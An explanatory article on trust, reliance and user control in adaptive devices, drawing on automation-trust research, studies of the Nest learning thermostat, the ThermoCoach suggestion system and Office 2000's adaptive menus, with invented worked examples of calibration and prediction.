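# Trust and control in devices that learn their users' habits

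## What an adaptive device is and what calibrated trust in it means

An adaptive device is a device or program that changes its behaviour based on what it has recorded about its user's behaviour. The Nest thermostat, for example, builds a heating schedule from how its owner turns the dial. Recommendation feeds, some insulin pumps and chatbots with a memory work on the same principle. All of them are automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines as a machine's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out. Researchers study when people trust such machines, whether the machines deserve that trust, and how much control people keep over what happens.

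The owner of an ordinary programmable thermostat configures it by entering a rule, such as 19 degrees at seven on weekdays. If the house is cold at seven, she can look up the rule and change it. An adaptive device instead runs on a learned profile, which is what the system has stored or inferred about its user. The profile may be a schedule, a set of weights (numbers that set how much each piece of evidence counts) or written notes. The user didn't write it and often can't read it.

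Older writing on automation uses a similar term, "adaptive automation", for systems that pass a task back and forth between person and machine as the situation demands. Those systems need not learn anything about the person.

### How the loop runs

Suppose the lights in a house learn from their owner. One evening at nine she dims the living-room lamp to watch a film, and the system records the time, the lamp and the brightness. After a few such evenings it infers that she prefers dim light at nine, and from then on it dims the lamp itself. She either leaves the lamp dim or turns it up again. The system records her response, and the cycle repeats.

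When the user dimmed the lamp to see the film, she gave the system an implicit input, which is ordinary behaviour that the system treats as a statement of preference even though the user did not intend it as one. Turning the lamp back up is an override, a user's action that replaces the system's decision, and the system also treats it as evidence about her. Many designs treat doing nothing as evidence too, but this is much harder to interpret, because she may like the dim light or may be in the kitchen.

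### Trust, and what people do about it

Trust is the user's belief that the system will do what the user needs in a situation where it could fail. Reliance is the user's act of accepting the system's decisions or leaving them in place. Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic controls. Strictly, they class trust as an attitude, which is based on beliefs about the machine and contributes to an intention to use it. People act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up would take more effort than it saves.

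Operators also tend to take over by hand when they trust themselves more than the controller, and they can be wrong to do so. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, even though the system's performance was derived from their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs. Users may likewise place too little trust in a device that learns to imitate them.

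Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the corresponding habits misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a user who relies badly on a device is not necessarily at fault.

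This literature proposes calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, both case by case and on average. Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

### Why an accurate average is not enough

A hypothetical device makes 100 changes, of which 80 are right. One user keeps them all. Another has noticed that the device is right 80% of the time, and she keeps 80% of the changes, picked at random. A third reverses 25 changes that she has some reason to doubt, and 15 of those are wrong.

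| User | Right changes kept | Wrong changes kept (over-reliance) | Wrong changes reversed | Right changes reversed (under-reliance) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Keeps 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Reverses 25 doubtful ones | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 85 |

The user who reverses changes at random has an exactly accurate opinion of the device, but she does worse than the user who never checks anything. If the device is right with probability p and a user keeps a random share q of its changes, her share of correct decisions is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When p is 0.8, this is 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when she keeps everything. Reversing changes helps only if she can spot errors well enough that more than half of the changes she reverses are wrong.

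That threshold assumes both mistakes do equal harm. If keeping a wrong change does c times the harm of reversing a right one, she should reverse any change whose chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + c). If c is 9, the threshold drops to 10%. A user who can't tell the changes apart should then reverse all 100, which amounts to switching the device off.

So the user has to know which changes to doubt. Lee and See describe this with two terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in what the machine can do makes only a small difference in how much she trusts it. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, the owner of the lights might trust them on weekday mornings and doubt them whenever she has guests.

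People can, to some extent, judge each system separately without help. In several experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Later results are more mixed, and at least one experiment found that a single inaccurate system lowered trust in the independent systems alongside it. To judge a system well, a user needs a mental model, her own idea of how the system works and when it errs.

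### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it, observing their behaviour, or both. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to what a system could do. Sixteen of the studies used the same standard questionnaire, and some others used only a single question. Behavioural measures include how often people comply with the system, how quickly they respond and how many errors they make.

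People's questionnaire answers and behaviour can disagree, because people rely on machines for reasons that have little to do with trust. They may just want less work. In one of the surveyed studies, a heavier workload led people to rely more on the system. People can also rate a system favourably without relying on it more. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more. In another experiment from the survey, people rated a more human-like system as more benevolent but behaved no differently towards it. With an adaptive device, a user may also leave a change in place because she never noticed it.

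Measuring calibration is even harder, because it requires comparing trust with the system's real capability. Many of the experiments compare people's trust ratings for a reliable system and an unreliable one. Researchers call the trust calibrated if the reliable system scores higher, but Wischnewski and colleagues point out that both scores could still be far too high. Correlating trust with reliability is better, though a user whose trust changes sharply with every change in reliability may be overreacting.

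Eighteen papers instead measured how far behaviour departs from an ideal. In one of these, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some of the images to an automated aid. The experimenters used the aid's reliability to calculate how many images participants should ideally hand over, so 18 counted as too much trust and 10 as too little. Applied to the invented device, this kind of count would wrongly rate the random user as perfectly calibrated, because she keeps exactly as many changes as the device gets right.

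*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment with the same limit. Players of a sorting game will decide how much of the work to give an automated partner that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and will rate their trust in it every 20 pieces. This should be useful for measuring trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. But the partner only misses pieces and never sorts one wrongly, so players have no bad decisions to identify.

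A larger gap is that all of the surveyed experiments took place online or in a laboratory. An hour in a laboratory is poorly suited to studying a device that learns over weeks in somebody's home.

### What learning makes harder

People cope well with a machine that keeps making the same error. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. Operators also learn to work around a lasting fault once they understand it, and their trust can then recover. This is harder with an adaptive device, because its errors change as it learns. By the time the owner of the lights has worked out that they get Fridays wrong, the system may have corrected Fridays and started to get Sundays wrong.

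Trust also lags behind changes in a device's capability. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation describes how trust changes after a fault, with most of the effect immediate and the rest gradual. In one data set, a model of this kind explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is the system's capability and τ is a time constant that is larger for people who change their minds more slowly. If capability rises steadily, trust trails it by the rate of the rise multiplied by τ. For example, if a device improves by two percentage points a week and its user's τ is three weeks (both figures are invented), she will underrate it by six points for as long as it keeps improving.

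Real users react more strongly to drops in reliability than to improvements, which the equation does not capture. In one study from the 2023 survey, people who saw reliability fall from perfect to 80% rated the system lower than one that had been 80% reliable throughout, while improvements did not raise ratings by as much. Users also trust a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it has improved. This is a problem for adaptive devices, because most of them have the least data about their user in the first week.

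The user's behaviour also contributes to the errors. Even in ordinary automation, trust and reliance affect each other. Lee and See describe how a slight difference in initial trust can lead one person to switch a controller on and another to work by hand. The first then sees it perform and trusts it more, while the second sees nothing that would change her mind. If the device is adaptive, the two people's devices also come to behave differently, because each has learned from a different record.

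The record can also mislead. Suppose the device in the example of 100 changes counts every change left in place as approved and every reversal as a correction. It collects 100 approvals from the user who keeps everything, including 20 for mistakes. It collects 20 corrections from the user who reverses at random, and 16 of them are wrong. Learning from those corrections would probably make the device worse, which would give that user more reason to distrust it than she had at the start. The selective user's corrections are more reliable, but 10 of the 25 are still wrong.

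### Four degrees of control

How much of this a user can catch depends on what the device may do without her. There are four settings worth distinguishing, and a product may offer any or all of them:

- **Off.** The device changes nothing.
- **Suggest.** It proposes a change and waits for approval. This is suggestion mode.
- **Act and notify.** It makes the change and tells the user.
- **Act silently.** It makes the change, and the user finds out from the result.

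Acting, with or without a notice, is automatic mode: the system applies what it has learned.

Suggestion mode gives the user a chance to stop every wrong change, but the invented device would have to ask 100 questions. It also yields better evidence, because a yes or a no is a deliberate answer, unless the user taps yes just to dismiss the question. Notices take less effort, but 80 of the 100 would report changes that need no attention. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often set alarms without considering how rarely the condition they detect occurs. A user who has stopped reading the notices is in effect using silent action. Wischnewski and colleagues describe the same shift in general terms, saying that when people become passive, they end up delegating their decisions to a system that was meant to assist with them.

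It may help to return to a lower level of automation now and then. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took over monitoring engine status by hand for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at spotting automation failures than those who left the monitoring automated throughout.

The four settings govern what a device does, but not what it records and keeps. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, asks whether users can challenge, correct or stop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf). A user can sometimes stop an adaptive device without correcting what it has learned. An override corrects one change but may leave the learned profile as it was. The owner of the lights can switch the learning system off for a month, switch it on again, and find that the lamp still dims at nine.

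## The Nest thermostat: a schedule learned from turns of a dial

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to learn from its users. It cost $249, compared with $30 to $40 for an ordinary programmable thermostat. Nest Labs, which Google later bought, wanted to fix a common problem with programmable thermostats, which is that many owners never enter a schedule. A good schedule saves energy through setbacks, periods when the heating or cooling runs less because everyone is out or asleep. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes a man whose thermostat had a button marked PRG, which he guessed stood for "program". He had never worked out how to use it, and he often waited up to two hours for his house to cool down.

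### From dial turns to a schedule

The Nest's learning feature, Auto-Schedule, built a schedule from the temperature changes an owner made with the ring on the wall unit or with a phone or web app, so she didn't have to program one. This took about a week, and the thermostat kept revising the schedule afterwards. The owner could also edit the schedule by hand, or switch Auto-Schedule off and use the Nest as an ordinary programmable thermostat.

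Nest Labs did not publish the algorithm, but owners could see some of its effects. One owner told Yang and colleagues that after he set 75°F (24°C) at 4:30 on a Wednesday, the thermostat added the same temperature to Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday.

According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), trials before the launch shaped the design. Users were unhappy when the thermostat saved energy by choosing a temperature they had never set. When it started with a ready-made schedule, they over-adjusted and ended up with a schedule that wasted more energy than if they had started with none. The finished product therefore started with no schedule and used only temperatures that its owner had chosen. This left the owner in control of the temperatures, but the schedule could be only as economical as her habits.

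Another feature, Auto-Away, saved energy when the house was empty. If the motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an economical temperature that the owner had set in advance.

Every turn of the dial therefore changed the temperature at once, as on any thermostat, and also served as implicit input for future days.

### A visiting daughter and an "arrogant" thermostat

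Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it, and sent in weekly screenshots of their thermostat schedules. The participants were living with a product that most of them had bought for themselves, a situation that laboratory experiments on trust cannot reproduce.

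One man was happy with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. He couldn't find a way to train it otherwise, and he told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

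Another user had nearly the opposite complaint. This user would set the temperature to 75°F in the evening and expect it to stay there at least for that night, but the thermostat would change it back. The user called the thermostat "arrogant" and wondered whether a setting could make it less so.

The daughter's visit influenced the schedule too much and the evening setting influenced it too little, but the thermostat received the same kind of input in both houses. A turn of the dial can mean "cooler while she is here", "cooler until morning" or "cooler from now on", and the Nest gave users no convenient way to specify which they meant. It also did not account for guests, humidity or sunshine when it learned. Yang and Newman think better sensors would have helped only partly, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

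Users had trouble understanding how the thermostat worked. One wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. Another could not tell whether it had finished learning, and wrote in his diary that the brief instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". He decided it would be easier to write the schedule himself. A third user deleted the temporary changes that his Nest had stored, found that it no longer learned anything, and assumed this was probably his own fault.

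Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that the learning did not work well. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or steady temperatures. The reliability of the same model therefore varied from house to house, and a new owner could not judge from its reputation how far to trust it in her own home.

### When Auto-Away got it wrong

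Auto-Away sometimes treated an occupied house as empty. One man working at home noticed he was getting warm and found that the house had reached about 80°F (27°C). He set the thermostat back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off. He wasn't sure this would solve the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

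He had relied on Auto-Away when it was wrong, and then he stopped using it, even at times when it might have been right. People notice an uncomfortable room fairly quickly, but they notice wasted energy only if they look at the record or the bill. Users who judge the thermostat by the discomfort it causes will therefore tend to give up Auto-Away, even if it saves energy.

Auto-Away also wasted energy in four of the ten diary households by not coming on when people left. During the hottest week, the user who called the thermostat arrogant found that it had not detected anyone's absence for several days, and set a fixed daytime schedule instead.

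Sometimes users could not tell whether their own actions had caused a problem. One couple's Nest at first switched to its away setting while they were at home, and they pressed the unit to cancel it. Later it hardly switched at all, and the husband suspected that they had cancelled it too often. Months afterwards he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. Both explanations fitted what he had seen, and the Nest displayed nothing that would show which was right.

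### Workarounds, and whose habits count

Participants were reluctant to give up the learning feature, even when they complained about it. Many changed their behaviour instead. One man had adjusted the temperature constantly in his first week because it was fun, and ended up with a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on changed the temperature no more than three times a day. Others edited the schedule by hand or checked it now and then for odd additions.

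By then the man who limited his changes was no longer giving purely implicit input, because he chose each turn of the dial partly for its effect on the learned profile. This worked, but he had to think about the schedule every time he was cold, and people buy a learning thermostat to avoid that sort of work.

The difficulty was greater in a shared home, because the thermostat kept one schedule and did not distinguish between the people who changed it. One man who lived with two others wondered how their combined adjustments affected what it learned. A father of two set the schedule manually because he thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low, and he did not want the thermostat to learn from them. His family could still turn the dial, but their adjustments no longer affected the next day's schedule.

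Yang and Newman heard mostly from people in his position. In 18 of the 19 households the main user was a man, usually the one who had bought and installed the Nest, and the researchers interviewed a second person in only four. Other members of the household often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat, so it was learning from their adjustments even though they took little interest in how it used them.

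For *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017) put self-learning heating into three British homes for five to six months. They warn that a phone app makes the controls more personal and the heating itself less visible, so people who share a home may come into conflict or not know what the others have changed.

### Three proposals

Yang and Newman drew three design ideas from what they had seen, though they did not build or test them.

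**Exception flagging** would let the device keep learning from ordinary behaviour, and users would only have to mark the changes it should not learn from. The father with the pregnant daughter could have marked the lower temperature as an exception and kept it out of the schedule. The software for this is simple, but deciding when to ask users about a change is harder, because they may not know at the time that it is exceptional and may not want to sort through old changes later.

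**Incidental intelligibility** means explaining a device a little at a time, during tasks people are already doing. Participants wanted to understand the thermostat's learning only when something had gone wrong. A thermostat might, for example, display "saved for every weekday" as its owner turns the dial, so that she learns how it works when she can most easily object.

**Constrained engagement** is the aim of getting occasional, thoughtful input from people without demanding much of their attention. Their input matters because only the household knows, for example, that five guests are coming to dinner. But a home may one day contain dozens of adaptive devices, too many for their owner to supervise closely. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had got this mostly right, because people enjoyed using it and so kept an eye on it.

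### A year later

The enjoyment did not last. In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, who had by then owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many could not remember when they had last looked at their schedule or at the Energy History, a record of when the heating and cooling had run. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

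One man had not checked either record for about a year. "I just have faith in it," he said. When the researchers asked why, he mentioned that the thermostat was computerised and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it, reasons that had little to do with whether the schedule was any good.

The researchers asked everyone to look at their current schedules and records, and people in four of the nine households found that the Nest was not doing what they had believed:

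- One man's away temperature was 80°F, although he let the house rise to 85°F on ordinary days when he was out. Setting the thermostat to "Away" for the weekend therefore made it cool the empty house more than usual.
- A couple had checked on a Friday that their Nest was in away mode. It had come out of that mode and cooled the house over the weekend while they were gone.
- A woman said that the thermostat knew what temperatures she and her husband liked at various times. Her husband then discovered that one of their two Nests had no schedule at all, although its learning was on.

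These are cases of over-reliance, and none of the owners had noticed anything wrong before the interview. The researchers point out that keeping users satisfied worked against saving energy, because people who were comfortable had no reason to check the thermostat. Knowing about the waste did not always help. One woman said she might start checking the thermostat before she left the house, but then admitted she wouldn't.

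This is also a difficulty for the three earlier proposals, which all need some attention from the user. People will not flag exceptions on a device they have stopped thinking about. In response, the follow-up paper suggested that the thermostat should sometimes take the initiative. It could propose a better schedule that the user can accept with one tap, or let an old schedule expire so that she has to choose again.

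### Treating inaction as satisfaction

In November 2014, Nest Labs instead introduced Enhanced Auto-Schedule, a redesign that inferred more from what users were already doing. The previous version had been poor at following changes after the first few weeks. In the company's example, an owner who had started with 72°F at 9 a.m. began, some weeks later, to turn it down to 69°F repeatedly. The new algorithm changed the schedule in response, which the old one would not have done. The redesign also took account of the room temperature and whether anyone was at home, and it treated a lack of adjustments as a sign that the user was satisfied.

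A good argument for this is that dial turns record only the moments when somebody wanted a change, and the hours when people left the dial alone are evidence too. Checking whether anyone is home also prevents the crudest mistake, which would be to treat an untouched dial in an empty house as a sign that people were comfortable.

An untouched dial is stronger evidence that the temperature suits the user if she usually turns the dial when she is uncomfortable. Suppose that the temperature suits her for a share s of the time, that she turns the dial with probability a when it doesn't, and that she never touches it when it does. If she leaves the dial alone, the probability that the temperature suits her is s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − a)). Let s be 0.7 (all the figures here are invented). If a new owner turns the dial 80% of the time when she is uncomfortable, leaving it alone raises the probability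 from 70% to 92%. If a year later she turns it only 20% of the time when she is uncomfortable, the probability rises only to 74%, so the thermostat learns almost nothing from her inaction.

In the three British homes, Kruusimagi and colleagues found that how closely people monitored the temperature predicted when they would override the system better than how far the temperature was from comfortable. For comparison, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi studied a woman with an ordinary thermostat. She once forgot to raise her winter setting from 64°F to 70°F when she got home, and realised only after her husband came in two days in a row and said the house was cold. The fact that she hadn't changed the setting was a poor sign that she had the temperature she wanted. But she concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think, in which case 70°F may have been warmer than she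 needed.

Nest Labs did not publish how much weight the new algorithm gives to inaction, but it tested the redesign as a whole. It recruited users for a six-week test in late summer, when most were running their air conditioning, and told all of them that they were getting a new version. Half got the new algorithm, while a placebo group got the old one under the new name. At the end, the company sent everyone a survey, and 83% answered.

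| | Old algorithm, presented as new | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature adjustments | 33.31 | 30.74 |
| Average schedule edits | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
| Preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |
| No preference | 50% | 38% |

More than a third of the placebo group preferred a "new" algorithm that was the same as their old one. Some of them may have seen a real improvement, since the old algorithm was still learning too, but the announcement probably explains much of the preference. Without the placebo group, Nest Labs could have reported that 46% of users preferred the redesign and only 16% preferred the old version. Compared with the placebo group, the redesign raised the share who preferred the new version by about 10 percentage points. Even that may overstate its benefit. Among people who had a preference, 72% of the placebo group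 and 74% of the other group chose the "new" version, so the redesign seems mainly to have led more people to notice a difference.

The behavioural figures are somewhat better evidence. People with the new algorithm adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. Fading attention is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups believed they were testing something new and should have lost interest at about the same rate. But the absolute differences are small, about two and a half adjustments and half an edit per person over six weeks. Nest Labs ran the trial on its own product, and its paper gives neither the number of participants nor any margin of error, so chance may account for some of the difference.

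### ThermoCoach: suggestions by email

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Michigan, among them Newman and Yang, built ThermoCoach, a system that left every temperature change to the user. "We want to make smarter people," said the project's leader, Kamin Whitehouse, in Mather (2015), *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*. Motion sensors and Bluetooth tags recorded for six weeks when people were at home, and the system calculated how likely someone was to be home at each time of day. It then suggested a schedule that kept the household's usual temperatures and added setbacks for the times when the house tended to be empty.

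Each household received one email that showed its current schedule beside three alternatives, called High Comfort, Energy Saver and Super Energy Saver. The email gave the expected saving for each alternative (5%, 7% or 10%) and its likely effect on comfort. The recipient could activate a schedule with one button or edit it with another.

The trial took place in Virginia in the summer of 2014. Every home got a Nest, and the researchers divided the homes into three groups. One programmed the Nest by hand with its learning features off, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand but also received suggestions from ThermoCoach. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, interviewed 36 households three times each. The homes with suggestions saved 4.7% more energy than those that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than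 those with automatic scheduling. Pisharoty (2014) reports in *ThermoCoach*, her thesis on the same trial, that ThermoCoach's schedules cut costs by 5% compared with programming by hand, while the Nest's automatic schedules raised them by 7%.

Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. The effect was clearest among the 15 homes, across all three groups, that had been keeping one temperature day and night. All six that received suggestions added setbacks, and none of the other nine did. One man had grown up believing that a constant setting is the most efficient. He doubted the advice but tried the High Comfort schedule because it seemed a safe way to find out. Seeing the alternatives side by side gave him a reason to question his belief, whereas the Nest's learning would have copied his constant setting into the schedule.

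Some households rejected ThermoCoach's suggestions because they were already at 80°F and thought a further rise extreme. One woman kept her house at 79°F in the daytime for her rabbits, but ThermoCoach's sensors detected only people, and it suggested 87°F (31°C). Another woman rejected a warmer setting at night because she was already having hot flushes. The households could ignore these suggestions after a glance at the email, whereas automatic mode would have made the house too hot for the rabbits.

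Asking users to approve schedules did not prevent every problem. One family accepted a schedule and changed it only after the fish in their tank began to look unhappy. One woman accepted a setback of 83°F without realising how high it was, then kept turning the thermostat down whenever she noticed the heat. It never occurred to her to check the schedule, and ThermoCoach did not follow up. She suggested that ThermoCoach should send another message when somebody keeps overriding its advice. In one home, an error stopped the new schedule from starting, and the family found out only in the final interview.

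The trial supports suggesting schedules to people, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from asking their permission. ThermoCoach also had more sensors than the Nest, and it aimed to cut waste, while Auto-Schedule mostly repeated what people had done for comfort. Separating these causes would have required a fourth group in which ThermoCoach applied its schedules without permission. That group might have saved even more, since the schedules would have taken effect without anyone answering an email, or its members might have switched the system off as soon as it left them too hot.

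The trial was also small, with 13 homes in one group and 23 in the other two combined. Most participants were highly educated and keen to save energy, and the researchers sent only one set of suggestions in one season. People may come to ignore such emails, as they came to ignore the Energy History. The trial took place before Nest's redesign of November 2014, so it compared ThermoCoach with the older Auto-Schedule.

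### Does it save energy?

Nest Labs put the savings much higher. It reported that Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away together had reduced peak-season running time by 19.8% for cooling and 16.2% for heating. It simulated savings of 23.1% for cooling and 19.5% for heating with the redesign, compared with 17.0% and 13.9% for the old algorithm on the same data.

The baseline for these figures is a thermostat that stays at the user's own 90th-percentile temperature, which in winter is close to the warmest she ever sets. The company calls this the standard method and cites independent support for it. The comparison is fair for someone who used to leave the heating on all day, but it overstates the saving for someone who already turned it down at night. The simulation used dial turns from people who had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installation. This was a sensible way to find preferences that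 the learned schedule had not influenced, but it could not show how people would respond to the new schedules.

Field results on energy savings vary. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Heat Pump Control Pilot Evaluation* (2014) found significant savings in homes with electric heat pumps, whose owners rated the Nest highly. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, an analysis of a Nest pilot in Washington State, found significant average savings but wide variation between homes. Some people lowered their settings after getting the thermostat and others raised them. *Do Smart Technologies Deliver* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that gave smart thermostats to randomly chosen households. It found no significant effect on energy use in 18 months of data, including more than 16 million hourly electricity readings. Google now cautions that the savings in any one home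 may be much higher or lower than average.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends heavily on how people use the thermostat. Yang and Newman thought their participants' savings came from their own efforts, not from the automation. One man saw in the Energy History that his air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the setting by one degree, the air conditioning ran for six or seven hours. Another suspected that playing with the Nest so much might have cost him an extra $300.

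Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was much easier to use than the thermostat it had replaced. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust it. With the Nest, she could change the temperature from her phone, which gave her more control whether or not the learning worked.

### The settings on the current model

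The learning feature on the fourth-generation Nest, released in August 2024, is called Smart Schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes its three settings. In Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and sends a notification. In Suggestions, it proposes each change in the Google Home app, and the user accepts or rejects it. In Off, it leaves the schedule unchanged. These settings cover three of the four degrees of control set out earlier, all except silent action.

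The thermostat also displays a message when it is learning from an adjustment, which is close to what Yang and Newman meant by incidental intelligibility. Google's instructions don't include a way to flag an adjustment as an exception when making it. A father whose daughter comes to stay can reject the resulting suggestion later, if he has chosen Suggestions and still reads them.

According to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, the existing schedule stays in place when the owner turns learning off, and if she turns it on again, the thermostat starts from the temperatures in that schedule. With learning off, the thermostat may still change the temperature when it detects that everyone has left, because a separate setting controls this. An owner who wants the thermostat to do only what she tells it has to turn off both settings.

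She can erase the temperature preferences the thermostat has learned by resetting Smart Schedule or clearing the weekly schedule. She cannot reverse a Smart Schedule reset, and the thermostat begins learning again straight after it. She can also edit or delete a single event in the schedule, but Google does not explain whether this removes the data that produced the event. If it doesn't, the event might come back.

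### Changes from outside the home

Certain utility programmes can also change what a Nest does. Google's *Nest thermostat software update history* lists two features from April 2013 that are available through them. Rush Hour Rewards reduces energy use at times of peak demand and earns the owner rewards from her energy provider. Seasonal Savings makes small changes to the schedule to save energy. Nest Labs had learned in its early trials that people resist temperatures they did not choose. Even so, Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report* found significant gas and electricity savings from a service similar to Seasonal Savings, at about the same level.

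The manufacturer can change how the thermostat learns. Between November 2011 and October 2012 it issued six updates that changed Auto-Away, several of which also changed Auto-Schedule. One that changed both came out in April 2012, between the two interviews with the man whose daughter was pregnant. Nobody knows whether it contributed to his change of mind. But an owner trying to work out how her thermostat learned had to keep up with the updates as well as the thermostat's growing record of her habits.

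The manufacturer can also withdraw its support. In April 2025, Google announced that it would stop supporting the 2011 and 2012 models and would sell no new Nest thermostats in Europe, Android Central reported in *Google is dropping support for the first two generations of Nest* (2025). According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, these models and the 2014 European version stopped connecting to the apps on October 25, 2025. Their owners can no longer control them remotely, check them from a phone or receive notifications, and the devices get no more software or security updates. Google offered owners in the United States and Canada the current model at nearly half price.

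People can still operate the old thermostats at the wall, and the automatic schedule still works, according to Engadget's *Don't throw away your old, unsupported Nest gadgets*. Owners have lost the remote control that Yang and Newman's participants liked best, though they still have the learning, which those participants liked least. They have also lost the apps in which the participants reviewed their schedules and energy records, so the learning is harder to supervise. A free open-source project called No Longer Evil offers replacement software that restores some or all of the lost functions, but a failed installation can leave the thermostat unusable. The unsupported thermostats still send diagnostic logs to Google.

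## Menus that rearrange themselves: accuracy against predictability

A thermostat's owner may take days to notice that it has learned the wrong thing. Someone using an adaptive menu finds out whether it predicted correctly each time she needs a command, so in an hour-long laboratory session researchers can observe hundreds of her decisions about whether to rely on it.

Microsoft built adaptive menus into Office 2000. A menu first opened in a short form that showed only some of its commands. To see the long form, the user rested the mouse in the menu for a few seconds or clicked an arrow at the bottom. Any command she chose from the long form appeared in the short one next time, and a command she had not used for a while disappeared from it. The program thus used her choices as implicit input and changed the menu without telling her.

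Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, cite a survey of 53 Word 97 users, many of whom wanted the functions they didn't use "tucked away" but still discoverable. Office 2000 tucked them away, but users could not see or edit the profile it learned. They could only reset it or turn the adaptive menus off. A user who needed a certain command every December could not keep it in the short menu all year.

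In a field study of Word 2000, 20 people could build a personal interface with only the functions they wanted and switch between it and the full interface. About 65% preferred this to Microsoft's menus, 15% preferred Microsoft's, and 20% asked for menus that never changed. Microsoft kept the short menus in Office XP, but in Office 2007 it replaced most of its menus with the Ribbon, a strip of tabs where commands largely stay in place.

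### When a prediction saves time

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt et al., 2008) distinguishes two qualities of an adaptive interface. Accuracy is how often the command a user needs appears in the area set aside for predictions. An interface is predictable if it follows a strategy that the user can easily model in her head. A list of her eight most recent commands is predictable even if it often omits the one she needs. A machine-learning system might be more accurate but less predictable, because she couldn't guess how it chooses commands.

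Suppose that a user takes 2 seconds to reach a command in the fixed menu and 1 second in the predicted area, and that checking the predicted area when the command isn't there adds 0.6 seconds (the figures are invented). If the area contains the right command with probability p, a user who always checks it first takes p + 2.6(1 − p) = 2.6 − 1.6p seconds on average, which is faster than using the fixed menu alone only if p is above 37.5%. A user who can foresee what the area contains checks it only when the command is there, so she takes 2 − p seconds on average and saves time at any accuracy above zero.

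| Accuracy | Always looks first | Foresees the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.12 s | 1.70 s |
| 50% | 1.80 s | 1.50 s |
| 70% | 1.48 s | 1.30 s |
| 90% | 1.16 s | 1.10 s |

Being able to predict the toolbar saves the user 0.6(1 − p) seconds per command, where p is the toolbar's accuracy, so predictability matters most when the toolbar is often wrong. It can also make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. With these figures, a perfectly predictable toolbar that is right half the time is about as fast as a completely unpredictable one that is right 70% of the time.

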